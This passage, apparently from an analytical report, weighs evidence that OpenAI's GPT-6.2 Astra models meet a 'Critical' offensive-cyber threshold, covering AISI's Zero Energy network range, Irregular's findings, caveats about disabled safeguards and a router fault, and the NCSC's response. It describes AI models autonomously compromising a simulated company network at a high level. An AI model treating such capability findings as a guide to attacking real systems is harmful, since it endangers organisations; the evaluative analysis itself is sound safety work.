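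GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is clear. Even if Sol had made only two attempts, Fisher's exact test comparing the two models would give a p-value of about 0.01. However, AISI says that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens.

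GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor and cost 39% as much, although OpenAI released the two models only about ten weeks apart.

AISI was particularly struck that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The behaviour is important evidence for the attack condition, which requires a new strategy, not just competent use of known techniques.

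Contamination is also much less of a concern here than on a public benchmark, because the range was new, it had no planted solution that a model could have learned, and AISI kept internet access off throughout.

### What Zero Energy left out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for judging a capability threshold but means the results don't apply to the public version. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before release, according to Constantin. Thesis9 cites OpenAI's statement to *The Guardian* that the company then launched the model with tighter safeguards.

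The other omissions weaken the evidence that the threshold itself was crossed. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no security team or AI defender was watching for or responding to intruders. Avoiding detection is also the skill in which Irregular found almost no improvement from Sol to Astra. Neither test is therefore good evidence that Astra could complete a long attack without someone noticing and stopping it.

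A fault in the range's router also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside the network and starting with a foothold separately.

Sol had the same advantage from the fault and still failed, so the fault doesn't explain why the Astra models beat it. The fault does matter for the claim that the models carried out an attack from start to finish, because breaking in from outside is normally the first part of an attack. The test also stopped once the model controlled the research systems, and didn't require it to steal anything, keep its access or do damage.

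Zorz lists several other ways the range differed from a real company. AISI turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets, because they didn't work well with its simulation. This may have made the range easier, since the models' goal was a login secret. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old systems. It isn't clear whether this made the attack easier or harder. A larger company would give an attacker more to search through but also more mistakes to exploit.

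AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is true of the models' ability in this environment, where better software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. But the models might do worse against a real company with an active security team, which would be a different and probably harder task.

### Does the evidence match the wording?

Each result bears on a different part of the Critical definition:

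| Evidence | Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, both versions | Exploit | Whether the model can find flaws in many systems |
| OpenAI's expert-led tests | Exploit | How many products it can attack, and how much the experts helped |
| FrontierCyber | Exploit | Whether it can attack the most difficult products |
| CyScenarioBench | Attack | Whether it can devise new strategies against hardened targets |
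| Zero Energy | Attack | Whether it can break in from outside and cope with active defenders |

OpenAI and AISI support the same rating with different evidence. The results OpenAI published on 1 September were nearly all about finding flaws and building exploits. AISI agrees that its results support a Critical rating but, as Thesis9 reports, refers in particular to the attack condition. AISI's test therefore supports the rating through a different condition rather than repeating OpenAI's measurement. This is valuable because meeting either condition is enough for the rating.

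AISI's supporting result also came after OpenAI had committed to a rating, so OpenAI could not have chosen its definition or its September evidence to fit a result published three months later. If Astra had failed on Zero Energy, the claim about end-to-end attacks would have had much less support, though OpenAI's rating could still have been right because Astra might still have met the exploit condition.

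Irregular found that Astra could pose a "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both Critical conditions require hardened targets, so this finding would count against the rating if Irregular and OpenAI meant the same thing by "hardened".

They probably didn't. OpenAI's definition doesn't include the word "fully", and Irregular doesn't explain its cutoff in its report. Irregular did find an exploitable flaw in a common browser, but only with one of the browser's protective layers switched off. OpenAI's experts reported that Astra got past that kind of layer in their own test. The difference could come from the choice of browser, the budget or help from the experts. It can't be only that AISI tested a newer model than Irregular did, because GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy too.

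The rating therefore depends on what "hardened" means. If it means a system that competent people designed using standard defensive practice, Zero Energy qualifies, and the Astra models' results are good evidence for most of the attack condition. If it means a target that a security team is actively defending, nobody has published a test showing that Astra meets the condition. Under either definition, the evidence still lacks a break-in from outside.

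OpenAI was still right to apply the Critical safeguards. Its own rules required them unless it could rule out the Critical level, and it could hardly do that for a model that had written complete exploits for a hardened browser and operating system. The claim that Astra "meets" Critical is plausible, but it depends more on judgment.

According to Thesis9, OpenAI's system card of 17 November rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical. AISI's supporting evidence doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Sol, which AISI didn't test. Its test did include the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed.

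### A crossing or a trend break?

The same results are much weaker evidence that progress has departed from its earlier trend. The Zero Energy range is too new to have an earlier trend, and AISI says it can't put a precise number on how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview first completed in the spring. Without that number, nobody can calculate a rate of growth from the two results.

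A moderate improvement at each step could also explain the change from no successes to success in every run. The published results don't show how far GPT-5.6 Sol got before it failed. If it usually failed near the end, the underlying gain could be fairly small.

AISI's surprise is still worth taking seriously. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, says that the speed of progress caught the institute off guard. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as quoted by Constantin. AISI has raised its forecasts repeatedly this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. The trend may be getting faster, or the forecasts may have been too cautious each time. The surprise would be much easier to interpret if AISI had published a forecast for this range in advance,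 with a margin of error.

Irregular's results show a large gain between two OpenAI models, Sol and Astra, released about two months apart. Two models are too few to establish a trend. Comparing Astra only with its predecessor also has the same weakness as Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with its own earlier models. If Sol was behind the best models from other companies, part of Astra's gain was catching up. An ordinary two-month gain could also be enough for a model to pass one difficult test.

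The evidence for a crossing is therefore fairly strong, while the evidence for a trend break is incomplete.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC used stronger language, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It published this on the same day as AISI's results, which it called "a significant step up in cyber capability", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Because the NCSC had helped review the range, its response is an interpretation of AISI's test and not a separate finding.

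The agency told organisations to reassess their risk, expose less of their systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. This advice is sensible, but Zero Energy offers little specific support for reducing internet exposure. The router fault let the models skip the outward-facing machines, so the test didn't measure how much those machines would have slowed them down.

In November the NCSC also reported "a marked rise" since September in real attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed much of this to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The rise shows that weaker models are already making familiar attacks faster and cheaper, which is reason enough to follow much of the NCSC's advice. It is not evidence that criminals have anything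 like Astra's ability to find unknown flaws, because the attackers exploited only known weaknesses.
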